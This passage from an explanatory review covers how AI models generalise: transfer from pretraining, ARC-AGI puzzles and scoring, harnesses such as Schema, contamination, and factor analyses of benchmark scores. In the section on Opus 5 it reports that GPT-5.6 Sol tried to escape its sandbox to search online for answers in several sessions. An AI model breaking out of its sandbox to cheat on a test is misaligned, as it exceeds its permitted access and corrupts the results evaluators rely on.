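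This is good evidence of far transfer, since captions and photographs contain no instructions for moving a robot's arm. It also suggests that transfer grows with scale, though two model sizes are too few to establish how the trend continues. Physical Intelligence later removed web data from the training of π0.5 and found that performance fell most on kinds of objects missing from the robot data. Web pretraining seems to help a robot mainly by helping it identify objects.

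Moving well in unfamiliar situations also takes varied experience of movement. *APT* (2026) reports on a robot controller with a pretrained component for producing movements. Without large-scale pretraining, the controller still generalised somewhat but did worse with unfamiliar objects, particularly in unfamiliar surroundings. Figure's comparison of robot models with and without pretraining on recorded human behaviour supports the same conclusion.

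Training on robot data can also destroy some of what a model learned in pretraining. *Actions as Language* (2025) attributes this to the great difference between robot data and web data. The paper's method expresses the robot's movements in ordinary words, so that the new training data looks more like the old. In more than 800 trials on real robots, the resulting controller could attempt new kinds of task and follow instructions in several languages. *Enhancing Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models by Preserving Pretrained Representations* (2025) also reports better generalisation, from combining the original visual features with retrained ones and mixing ordinary image-and-text problems into the robot training. If protecting pretrained knowledge makes a robot more adaptable, much of its adaptability must come from pretraining.

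### New ability or better access

Training on games or mathematics might give a model a new general ability, or it might make the model use abilities from pretraining more reliably. Most of the evidence from language models favours the second explanation.

Models that have already had post-training gain little from training on games. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 19.5 percent in mathematics before Molfetta and colleagues trained it on board games and 19.2 percent afterwards, a result that a lack of room for improvement can't explain. The quality of the games also matters less than one would expect if they were teaching the model to reason. Qwen3-4B-Base gained 12.5 points in mathematics from games played by experts and 9.8 points from games played by a crude rule-following program. Li and colleagues found that about 1,000 recorded games were enough for nearly the whole benefit.

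The subject of the training doesn't seem to matter much either. Training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model's reasoning about SPIRAL's games raised its average to 60.6 percent, and using the larger model's reasoning about other problems raised it to 60.8 percent. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the replies, improved performance in mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics did. An overview of *SPIRAL* by one of its authors describes the method as "selecting generalizable Chain-of-Thought patterns from pretrained LLMs", which is close to the access explanation.

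Cheng and colleagues compared 16 answers to each question from before training with 16 from after, and 12.7 percent of the later answers used a strategy absent from the earlier 16. Some of these strategies may be new. But a strategy that a model uses once in a hundred attempts has an 85 percent chance of not appearing in 16, so many of them were probably rare before training. Training could also have produced the BoxNet result by making rare strategies common.

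Counting successes over many attempts is also an imperfect test. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64 percent chance of getting a question right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model's success over that many attempts may therefore be partly luck, and a model that no longer succeeds after further training has not necessarily lost an ability.

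Better access to abilities a model already has helps its users, since a method that works once in a thousand attempts is of little use. Whether post-training adds abilities or brings out existing ones matters more for the claim about scaling. If it mostly brings out existing ones, then the breadth comes from pretraining, as the proponents of prediction argued. The Dota player and the robot hand had no such pretraining, so the success of language models does not imply that more practice would have made those systems general.

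### Small models and selective reporting

Nearly all the language models in these experiments had between 4 and 14 billion parameters, and their extra training was brief. SPIRAL trained its models for 400 steps, and Cheng and colleagues trained theirs for 200. Leading companies train much larger models for much longer. A short period of reinforcement learning might only change which of its existing strategies a model uses most, while a long one might combine them into new ones. The experiments on small models cannot rule this out, and the companies have not published comparable experiments on their own best models.

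The tests are also more alike than the phrase "far transfer" suggests. Many studies use the same few collections of mathematics and science questions. Most of these consist of short problems with one correct answer, and like the games, they reward keeping track of the situation, considering alternatives and committing to a choice. Improvement on them is weak evidence that a model would get better at managing a project or judging an essay. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) found that agents, models that act over many steps, did better in unfamiliar domains when their training environments contained richer information, and generalised better when they reasoned step by step during training.

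Researchers are more likely to publish methods that worked than ones that didn't. SPIRAL's weaker results came to light because other teams needed a baseline for their own methods. Researchers can also stop training when scores are highest. When Li and colleagues applied SPIRAL's learning algorithm to their larger collection of games, scores typically peaked within the first 40 steps. They then fell well below their starting point for most of the remaining training, so reporting only the best score would have made the result look like a modest success.

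## Tests built from unfamiliar tasks

Most transfer experiments measure improvement on published questions, which a model trained on much of the internet may have already seen. To reduce this advantage, test designers can keep their questions private, write them after a model's training ends, or invent tasks unlike any already published. Limiting attempts stops a model from succeeding by trying every option. Giving people the same tasks without preparation shows how hard the tasks are for someone relying on general ability.

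These precautions are imperfect. Outsiders can test a closed model only by sending their questions to its developer's computers, which gradually makes private questions less private. A human baseline also depends on whom the designers recruit and how they summarise the results.

### What fresh questions reveal

Hugh Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training models, measured contamination in 2024. GSM8K, the collection of school-level maths problems, had been on the internet since 2021. The researchers wrote about 1,200 new problems of similar style and difficulty and compared models' scores on the two sets. Several families of models scored lower on the new problems, by up to about 8 percentage points. The gap tended to be larger for models that gave GSM8K's questions a higher probability, as one would expect if those models had seen the questions in training.

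The leading models of the time did about equally well on both sets, so the fresh test confirmed their original scores. But fresh questions of a familiar type cannot rule out extensive practice on similar problems, because a model may have trained on a million other school problems without seeing these 1,200. François Chollet's puzzles address this by using a different rule in every task.

### ARC-AGI-1 and the reasoning models

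Chollet published the puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 to test how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and then a new "before" grid. The test-taker must work out the rule and produce the matching "after" grid exactly, in at most two attempts. In one task, the rule is to draw pale blue diamonds symmetrically around red lines. The tasks require no language or specialist facts, only ideas about objects, shapes and counting that young children have.

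Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report that two people who tried the private tasks scored 97 and 98 percent. Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026), in *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, cite a study in which the average worker on an online job platform did less well, solving 77 percent of a public set.

Computers did far worse for years. In 2020 the first competition attracted 913 teams, and the winner solved about 20 percent of the private tasks by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Scores hardly improved until 2024, although language models grew enormously in the meantime. That year a team reached 53.5 percent with test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters using the examples in each new puzzle. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored about 88 percent at about $4,500 per task. A year later GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5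 percent at $11.64 per task, nearly 400 times less.

Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop set up the ARC Prize Foundation to run the tests. Its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) argues that scaling up pretraining alone never solved the puzzles, and that models which answer without reasoning step by step still do poorly on them. This counts against the idea that pretraining is sufficient for general intelligence, but it does not show that pretraining was unnecessary, since the reasoning models were built from pretrained ones.

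### Why the second version did not last

ARC-AGI-1 had two weaknesses. According to Vahdati and colleagues, most of its tasks took just one or two steps of reasoning, and a program with enough computing power could find many of the rules by brute force. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required solvers to apply several rules in sequence, or rules whose meaning depended on context. A typical task took people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 on ARC-AGI-1.

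The foundation says that people can solve 100 percent of ARC-AGI-2. This is a group result, meaning that at least two people solved each task in the final set. The average individual scored 60 percent, so a model could score higher than that and still appear nearly 40 points short of "human" performance.

Chollet had expected o3 to score under 30 percent on the new version even with a lot of computing power, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. The best score in the 2025 competition, which limited computing power, was 24 percent at $0.20 per task. Commercial models improved faster. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31 percent at $0.81 per task, and a harness from the company Poetiq raised this to 54 percent at $31 per task. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons at great length, had reached 84.6 percent at $13.62 per task.

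By then the foundation had reason to doubt what such scores meant. When it checked Gemini 3, the model's reasoning included "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are the colour codes used in ARC's files, but the prompt contained only numbers and no reference to ARC. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC data, though not necessarily the private answers. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. The private tasks then resemble puzzles the model has practised. The foundation believes that this happened with both early versions, "either incidentally or intentionally".

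In the 2026 competition, four teams passed 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2's private tasks, and the winner reached 91.25 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all the winning systems run offline. Anyone can now build a strong solver for this kind of puzzle.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaced the grids with small games. A player sees a picture of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys or click on a square. Players get no instructions, so they have to discover what the keys do, how each game works and how to win by experimenting. In one game, the player carries a symbol that must match a target. Touching certain markers rotates the symbol or changes its colour, and every move uses energy, which the player can replenish at stations that work only once.

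Each game has several levels, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and similarities to existing games. They also checked that the games differed from one another, and considered two games too similar if a single program could play both and was less than half as long as two separate programs. Except in the introductory levels, a player pressing keys at random was supposed to complete a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

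The foundation published 25 games and keeps the rest private, with 55 for testing commercial models and another 55 for its competition. The private games are harder and use mostly different mechanisms, so practising the public ones helps less than it did with the earlier puzzles.

The ARC Prize Foundation had ten members of the public try each game at a test centre in San Francisco, and kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* states that people and models received the same instructions and neither group was told it was taking an ARC test. "100 percent solvable by humans" therefore means that at least two people in ten completed each game, though for many games six or more did.

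### How the score works

The score rewards a player for finishing levels in few actions. For level l, let h be the human baseline and a the number of actions the AI took. The baseline is roughly the median for the people who completed that level. The level score is

Sₗ = min(1.15, hₗ / aₗ)²

A level the AI fails scores 0. Squaring makes waste expensive, so taking twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25 percent and taking ten times as many earns 1 percent. The limit of 1.15 prevents one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. The score for the whole game weights each level by its number:

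E = Σ l · Sₗ / Σ l

Suppose a game has three levels with baselines of 20, 30 and 40 actions. An agent takes 40 actions on the first and 30 on the second, then fails the third.

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 40 | Failed | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The total is 2.25 out of a possible 6, or 37.5 percent. Another rule caps the score at the weighted share of levels completed, here 3/6 or 50 percent, however few actions the agent took on the first two levels. Finishing the third level in 40 actions would have raised its score to 87.5 percent.

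The final score is the average over all the games, and it reflects both whether a system can solve them and how few actions it needs. A system that won every game but always took twice as many actions as the baseline would score 25 percent, the same as one that played a quarter of the games perfectly and made no progress in the rest.

### From less than 1 percent to 100

At the launch in March, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent on the private games. Its successor and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were still below 1 percent that spring, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent in July, Claude Opus 5 then scored 30.2 percent, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September.

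By December there were two official ways of testing a model, and they gave very different results:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | Not reported |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. With the standard harness, only the notes a model selects carry over to its next move. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses the record when it gets too long. The adapter improves the model's memory but gives no hints about the games.

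The standard harness is the same for every company's model, so its scores are better for ranking them. Fable 5.2 leads on it, although nobody knows how it would compare with the others if it had an adapter. For estimating what a model can do, the adapter seems fairer, because a person playing the same game does not forget most of their reasoning after every key press. EconoTimes (2026) noted that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra emphasised the 99.9 percent. That score was more favourable to the company, but the foundation measured both scores itself and published them together.

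GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. In the standard harness, raising its reasoning setting from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6 to 62.7 percent and cut the cost of the whole test from $48,000 to $26,000, because a model that works out the rules sooner makes fewer moves. With the adapter, the test cost about $19,000, or roughly $340 per game.

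### The same kind of game as text

The early scores may have understated what models could do, because the games are visual. Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues tested this in *DiG-bench* (2026) by creating text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games. They replaced the grids with short strings of characters and kept the logic as similar as they could. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4 percent on the private games at launch, cleared every level of all five. It averaged 29 steps per level, compared with 47 for people, though the medians were almost equal.

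This suggests that the visual format accounts for part of the difficulty. The comparison is rough because some of the original puzzles are inherently spatial in a way the text versions could not reproduce. The text versions may also have been easier for reasons unrelated to vision. The foundation argues that perception was not the obstacle. It points to a variant of one game in which Opus 4.6 scored 0 percent alone and 97.1 percent with a harness built by researchers at Duke University, even though the model received the pictures in the same form both times. This result doesn't settle the matter, because a harness can help a model interpret a picture as well as plan. A reasonable reading is that the format held back the models of early 2026 but no longer holds back GPT-6 Astra.

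DiG-bench consists of 70 new text games with hidden rules, 49 of them private. A typical rule is that lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Many games offer a "creative mode" for free experimentation, and players are not penalized for extra steps within the limit. At least one volunteer beat each game on a first attempt, sometimes after more than an hour. The volunteers were keen puzzle-solvers, so their results set a demanding standard.

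Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18. When the researchers told Gemini the rules, without any advice on strategy, it won 69. Gemini could therefore carry out the plans needed to win but often failed to discover the rules. This evidence is unusually clean because only Gemini's knowledge of the rules changed between the two conditions.

Gemini won a similar share of the public and private games. The researchers collected these results before or around the time they released the public games, so the similarity mainly shows that the two sets are equally hard. If a future model does much better on the public games than on the private ones, the likely reason will therefore be contamination.

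### Schema and the role of the harness

Schema is a harness that makes a language model behave somewhat like an experimental scientist. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle of four steps. The model writes a program expressing its current theory of the game. The harness runs the program against every move so far and reports any wrong predictions. Once the theory fits, the model searches inside the program for a sequence of actions that should reach a goal, without using any moves in the real game. The harness then carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as something unexpected happens.

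The researchers compared Schema with the basic harness and with ordinary coding tools, in which the same models could write notes and run programs as they liked. The scores are for the 25 public games:

| Model | Coding tools | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

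In the basic harness, the same four configurations scored between 1.2 and 20.2 percent. Nobody changed the models' parameters, so the models must already have had some form of the ability to work out these games, but they did not use it reliably without help. On the ten hardest games, Opus 4.8 scored 72.9 percent with the full system. Its score fell to 58.8 percent when it had to write its theory in prose instead of code, and to 52.4 percent when plans continued after a failed prediction.

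These results come from the public games, which are easier than the private ones and which the builders could study while they worked on the harness. For this reason, the foundation refuses to treat public scores as evidence of progress. To make the point, it released a harness that scores 100 percent on those games by replaying human moves. Schema's first release, in July, was also scored more leniently than the later paper. Zeng, Wang and colleagues disclosed in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that games scoring below 80 got a second run with a different model or setting, and the higher score counted.

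Similar caution applies to a widely shared result for Opus 5. 凤凰网's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the developer Jeremy Berman gave the model a plain coding environment with no special instructions. The model wrote 269 programs and scored 96.2 percent, which the report contrasts with its official score of 30.2 percent. But the official score is for private games and Berman's is for public ones, so the coding environment cannot explain the whole difference. In the same set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7 percent and tried to escape its sandbox to look for answers online in 7 of 25 sessions. Designers of such tests evidently have to isolate the model as well as hide the questions.

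Results on other tests are better evidence that Schema is more than a set of techniques specific to ARC. On DiG-bench's 21 public games, GPT-6 Astra in the basic harness won 11 at medium effort, 16 at high and 19 at maximum. With Schema, it won 19, 20 and 21. In MazeBench, a three-dimensional world of 256 rooms, it had collected 30 gems with Schema after about 20,700 actions, compared with 23 in OpenAI's own coding tool. Other harnesses have not transferred as well to new tests. Opus 5 scored 95.5 percent on ARC-AGI-3's public games with Prime Agent, but on the hardest DiG-bench games it did no better with Prime Agent than in the basic harness.

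On DiG-bench, the harness also mattered less when the model thought longer. Schema added eight wins at medium effort and only two at maximum. GPT-6 Astra had begun to do something similar to Schema unprompted. ARC Prize found that in its games the model wrote compact symbolic descriptions of the rules in its own shorthand and planned with them. The foundation had predicted in its launch paper that the best ideas from harnesses would end up inside commercial models, as step-by-step reasoning had. If that is right, a model's score with a harness may indicate what a model will later do without one. The habit of writing down rules and planning with them is some evidence of general progress, provided the model acquired it from broad training and not from thousands of imitation ARC games.

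### Training for the format

That proviso is a serious problem for the test. According to Vahdati and colleagues, the foundation released a preview of six games in July 2025, so companies knew what ARC-AGI-3 looked like months before its full launch, and a high score brought publicity. Private games prevent a model from memorising answers, but a developer could still produce any number of similar games and train on them. Battleday and colleagues speculate about a milder problem, that companies now train models in so many simulated environments that many short games resemble something in the training.

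The foundation responds partly through the test's design. It deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, and it excludes systems built for the test from the official ranking. In its paper, the foundation distinguishes agents prepared for particular games from agents prepared for ARC games in general, and rejects both as evidence of general intelligence. It compares the intended test to one taken by a person who arrives at the test centre without having heard of ARC.

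The foundation runs the models itself, so it can enforce the rule about harnesses, but it cannot inspect their training data and says only that it discounts targeted gains "to the extent possible". The competition shows how extensively a system can be prepared for the test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.6 percent on the public ranking using a compressed open-weight model and a single processor. It learned each game only through notes and scripts, but its designer had engineered the whole system for these competitions, and one submitted version used parameters from reinforcement learning. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

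Tests from other makers can avoid this problem. DiG-bench appeared in August 2026, and its games have no grids and follow different rules from ARC's. GPT-6 Astra came out about three weeks later and won 19 of the 21 public games without a special harness. That would be surprising if the company had trained it only on imitation ARC games. The result is consistent with a broader ability to discover rules, but also with training on many kinds of game. DiG-bench's private set would be a stronger test.

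### One aptitude or many

A second objection, which applies even if nobody trained for the format, is that working out the rules of small, tidy puzzles may be one skill among many. Gary Marcus made this point in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), on the day the model's result came out. He called the score impressive but "not —despite the name of the task—proof of AGI", and expected trouble with open-ended work, where answers are hard to verify. In November, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that users were complaining of faults in GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model to score 100 percent.

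Very small networks best support the objection. The Tiny Recursive Model, with 7 million parameters, scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1. CompressARC, which has 76,000 parameters and no pretraining, learns each puzzle from scratch. It scored 20 percent, about the same as the winner of the 2020 competition. Neither can hold a conversation or write software. If a narrow system can do well on the puzzles, the score alone does not measure breadth. A high score is stronger evidence of breadth when the model was built for other purposes.

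Chollet and his colleagues largely accept this. They describe the series as a measure of the "residual gap" between current AI and the ability to learn any skill as efficiently as a person, and do not say that passing a version proves general intelligence. A failure is therefore more informative than a success, since a system that cannot learn a game most people find easy lacks some ability, and success does not rule out other gaps. The third version adds exploring, choosing goals and planning to what the first two tested. The foundation also argues that the mathematical proofs of 2026 drew on the same set of abilities. That is plausible, but describing the proofs and the tests in the same terms does not measure whether they require the same abilities. Statistical comparisons of many tests are a better way to find out which abilities rise together.

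Chollet measures progress toward AGI by whether designers can still replace the tests that models pass, though replacing them can make the goal look like a moving target. In his comments on o3, he wrote that AGI will have arrived when creating tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI" becomes impossible. By that standard, the useful number is how long each version lasts. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years and ARC-AGI-2 about one. A model with a provider adapter reached 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3 just over five months after the test's full launch, although no entry has yet won the competition's grand prize for it. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. Many people would find such tasks hard too. If the designers can no longer find tasks that are easy for people but that models fail, Chollet's condition will be closer to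 being met.

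## Statistical studies of scores across many tests

A high score on ARC's puzzles could reflect one aptitude or a wider ability. Researchers can investigate this by checking which scores rise and fall together across many models and tests. Psychologists have long done the same with people. In 1904 Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single "general intelligence" explained the pattern.

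### One number for many scores

Suppose that seven invented models take three tests:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Science | Value of g that fits all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 35 | 0 |
| B | 45 | 40 | 50 | 1 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 65 | 2 |
| D | 75 | 80 | 80 | 3 |
| Maths specialist | 90 | 20 | 20 | None |
| Coding specialist | 20 | 90 | 20 | None |
| Science specialist | 20 | 20 | 90 | None |

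For each of models A to D, one number, g, is enough to work out every score. The maths score is 30 + 15g, the coding score is 20 + 20g, and the science score is 35 + 15g. No single value of g fits a specialist. The maths specialist's 90 in maths requires a g of 4, but its 20 in coding requires a g of 0.

Factor analysis looks for such numbers in real scores, where the fit is never exact. In its simplest form, the score of model j on test i is

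xᵢⱼ = aᵢ + bᵢgⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is a constant for the test, bᵢ (the loading) is how strongly the test depends on g, and eᵢⱼ is whatever g leaves unexplained. If one such number accounts for much of the variation across many tests, statisticians call it a general factor. A related technique, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. If k tests all correlate with one another equally, at r, the first component's share of the variation is

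share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

If every pair of five tests correlates at 0.7, the first principal component accounts for 76 percent of the variance in scores. It would still account for 20 percent if the tests were unrelated, so a high share is less impressive when it comes from a few tests.

If AI progress were narrow, each new model would improve mainly on the tests its developer had worked on, and its rank in coding would be a poor predictor of its rank in science. If models were becoming generally capable, their scores would rise together and a general factor would appear. A general factor can also appear for other reasons, so finding one is not conclusive evidence that models are becoming generally capable.

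### What the studies found

Ryan Burnell and colleagues applied factor analysis to language models in 2023. According to Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), they found three factors, which they named language modelling, reasoning and comprehension. Their statistical model fitted the data poorly, which they had expected because they had only 29 language models. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, and separately Yangjun Ruan and colleagues, studied more models in 2024. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* and Krakauer's *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* appeared in 2026.

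| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation in the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | About 30 | 33% of the variation the tests share |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 7 | About 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates. They expected separate factors like those psychologists find in people, such as reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not fit that structure to the data. They interpreted their results as achievement rather than intelligence because they saw little evidence that the models could handle unfamiliar problems. Chollet draws a similar distinction between skill and the efficiency of acquiring it.

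An ordinary scaling law predicts scores from computing power, but some families of models gain more ability than others from the same amount. Ruan and colleagues instead predicted each model's score from its first three components, which captured 97 percent of the variation, using an S-shaped curve. They fitted the curve to weaker models and used it to forecast how stronger ones would do on other, more complex tasks, including some that Jason Wei and colleagues had called emergent. These "observational scaling laws" predicted scores better than computing power or model size did. The components therefore contain information about tasks that the researchers did not use to calculate them.

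In people, the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation, as Krakauer notes. The higher figures for models do not mean that models have more general intelligence than people, because several of the studies used few tests and the models differed enormously in size and age.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ivanov used to compare models with equal loss, turns the common pattern into a scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method. Each model has a capability C, each test has a difficulty D and a slope s, and the expected score is

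score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

A computer estimates all these values together, so two models can be compared even if they have never taken the same test, as long as other models connect the tests they did take. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On an imaginary test with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, they would score 27 and 73 percent, and a model at 160 would score 88 percent. ProPakistani (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 set a record in June 2026, one point above GPT-5.5 Pro's 160.

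A model needs results on at least four tests to get a value. A highly specialised model may get a low value even if it is excellent in its own field, which is appropriate for a measure of breadth.

The ranking does not depend much on Epoch AI's choice of tests. *Messier* (2026) ranked 74 models using a different collection of tests, and its ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with Epoch AI's. Epoch AI also compared 17 tests and found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different categories. A model's rank on one coding test therefore predicts its rank in maths almost as well as it predicts its rank on another coding test. Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

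### Size, date and effort

Suppose models A to D in the invented table are four yearly releases from a company with separate maths, coding and science teams, and each team improves only its own skill. The three tests would still correlate perfectly, and one number would still fit every score, even though the models had no common ability. Real models differ in size, release date and developer effort all at once, and each of these can raise all the scores together.

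Krakauer tested how much of the pattern came from release dates. For each of five tests, he fitted a straight line relating score to date, which accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the variation. He then analysed how far each model lay above or below the line. The first component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, so release dates alone do not explain the general factor. But this adjustment does not remove the difference between a company's flagship and a small, cheap model from the same month.

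Krakauer also argues that the general factor has weakened as models specialise. On four tests, it accounted for 92 percent of the variance in scores among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64 percent among four models from the period when reasoning models arrived. He acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm the change. With so few models, even unrelated tests would often produce a figure of about 64 percent.

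His other sign of specialisation is that, after he removed the first component from the five tests, most correlations turned negative, averaging −0.24. Arithmetic largely explains this. The five tests counted almost equally towards the component, so what remained of each model's scores had to add up to about zero, which forces the average correlation to be near −0.25.

Kearns examined the effect of size as part of a study of construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Tests of the same ability should correlate more strongly with one another than with tests of other abilities. If maths tests correlated as strongly with history quizzes as with one another, they would not be evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

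Kearns analyzed the scores of 4,395 open-weight models on 19 kinds of reasoning problem. The average correlation between the problems was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted by each model's size. An ordinary factor analysis produced one dominant factor, which accounted for 72 percent of the variation the problems shared. Kearns suspected that this factor mainly reflected size, and built a statistical model that combines factor analysis with scaling laws, in which size affects abilities and abilities affect scores through an S-shaped curve. This model produced three factors instead of one dominant factor, and they accounted for 41, 36 and 14 percent.

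The S-shaped curve, rather than accounting for size, made the general factor look like an illusion. When Kearns used the curve without size, the split was almost the same, at 41, 37 and 14 percent. The curve has this effect because it treats a rise from 90 to 95 percent as a bigger step than a rise from 50 to 55. The combined model also predicted scores on left-out problems with about a fifth less error than the method of Ruan and colleagues, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The number of factors evidently depends on technical choices about how to treat the scores. The remaining correlation of 0.48 is stronger evidence that models have something in common besides size.

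The claim about scaling is that size causes general capability, so it predicts a general factor that rises with size. Removing size from the analysis therefore removes the effect that needs testing. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, measured that effect in more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard. They assumed that each answer depends on a general factor and on a separate factor for the test it belongs to. They then estimated how each factor changes with the number of parameters, adjusting for who had submitted each model and how the submitter had tuned it.

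A tenfold increase in parameters raised the general factor by 1.05 units. It raised the separate factor for MMLU-Pro, a knowledge-heavy exam, by 0.52, and changed the separate factors for the other five tests by between −0.08 and 0.13. Larger models were therefore better mainly at what the six tests have in common. Tuning models to follow instructions had a much narrower effect, raising the separate factor for a test of that skill by 1.82 units and slightly lowering the general factor.

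This is the best statistical support for the view that scaling makes models more broadly capable, but all six tests consist of written questions. Developers also usually train larger models on more text and with more computing power, so the number of parameters reflects those differences too. When Hardy and colleagues ranked models by the general factor, only one model from the leaderboard's top 1 percent stayed in the top 1 percent, although about 90 percent of those in the top tenth stayed in the top tenth. The highest places seem to depend heavily on something other than general capability.

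### A common ability or many separate ones

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds in which test scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, there are many independent abilities, and developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all.

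The index combined 39 tests at the time. Epoch AI analysed only those created in 2023 or later, and the first component captured about half of the variation. A second component was of borderline statistical significance. Models scored high on it if they were good at acting over many steps, such as operating a computer, but relatively weak at vision and advanced maths. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because the five highest models were versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were from OpenAI. Epoch AI had filled in missing scores from those of similar models, which may have made the tests look more alike than they are.

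Epoch AI regards Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had focused on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at maths. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that recent Claude models still did better at software engineering than their general index predicted, but that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had come within a point of the prediction in maths. The smaller gap in maths fits either world, because Anthropic may have trained its models on more maths, or their coding skill may have begun to improve their maths.

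A better comparison would use models of similar size, date and training budget from several developers. Researchers would rank them on familiar tests, then give them a new test of an unusual ability that no developer had prepared for. The familiar ranking would predict results on the new test about as well as the familiar tests predict one another in the deep world, but would predict almost nothing in the contingent world.

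Epoch AI suggests a similar check and names two obstacles. Outsiders do not know what is unusual for a model, because they have not seen its training data. Tests that leading models do badly on also tend to attract the most attention, so the available tests are not a fair sample. Transfer experiments avoid the second obstacle, and their mixed results suggest that, at least for small models, reality is somewhere between the two worlds.

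### Uneven abilities

A general factor describes how models differ from one another, but not what they all lack. If every model scores zero on a test, the test has no variation and drops out of the analysis. Omitted tests have no effect either, and few collections include robot tasks or require a model to learn over weeks, so weakness in these areas cannot lower the shares in the studies above. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats its own figure of 75 percent partly as a warning that many popular tests measure the same thing.

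*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from a list of human abilities. The list comes from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of factor analyses of human test results. Aguilera Briones compared this psychological approach with other definitions. Each of the ten abilities counts for up to 10 points, and a total of 100 would match a well-educated adult.

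| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
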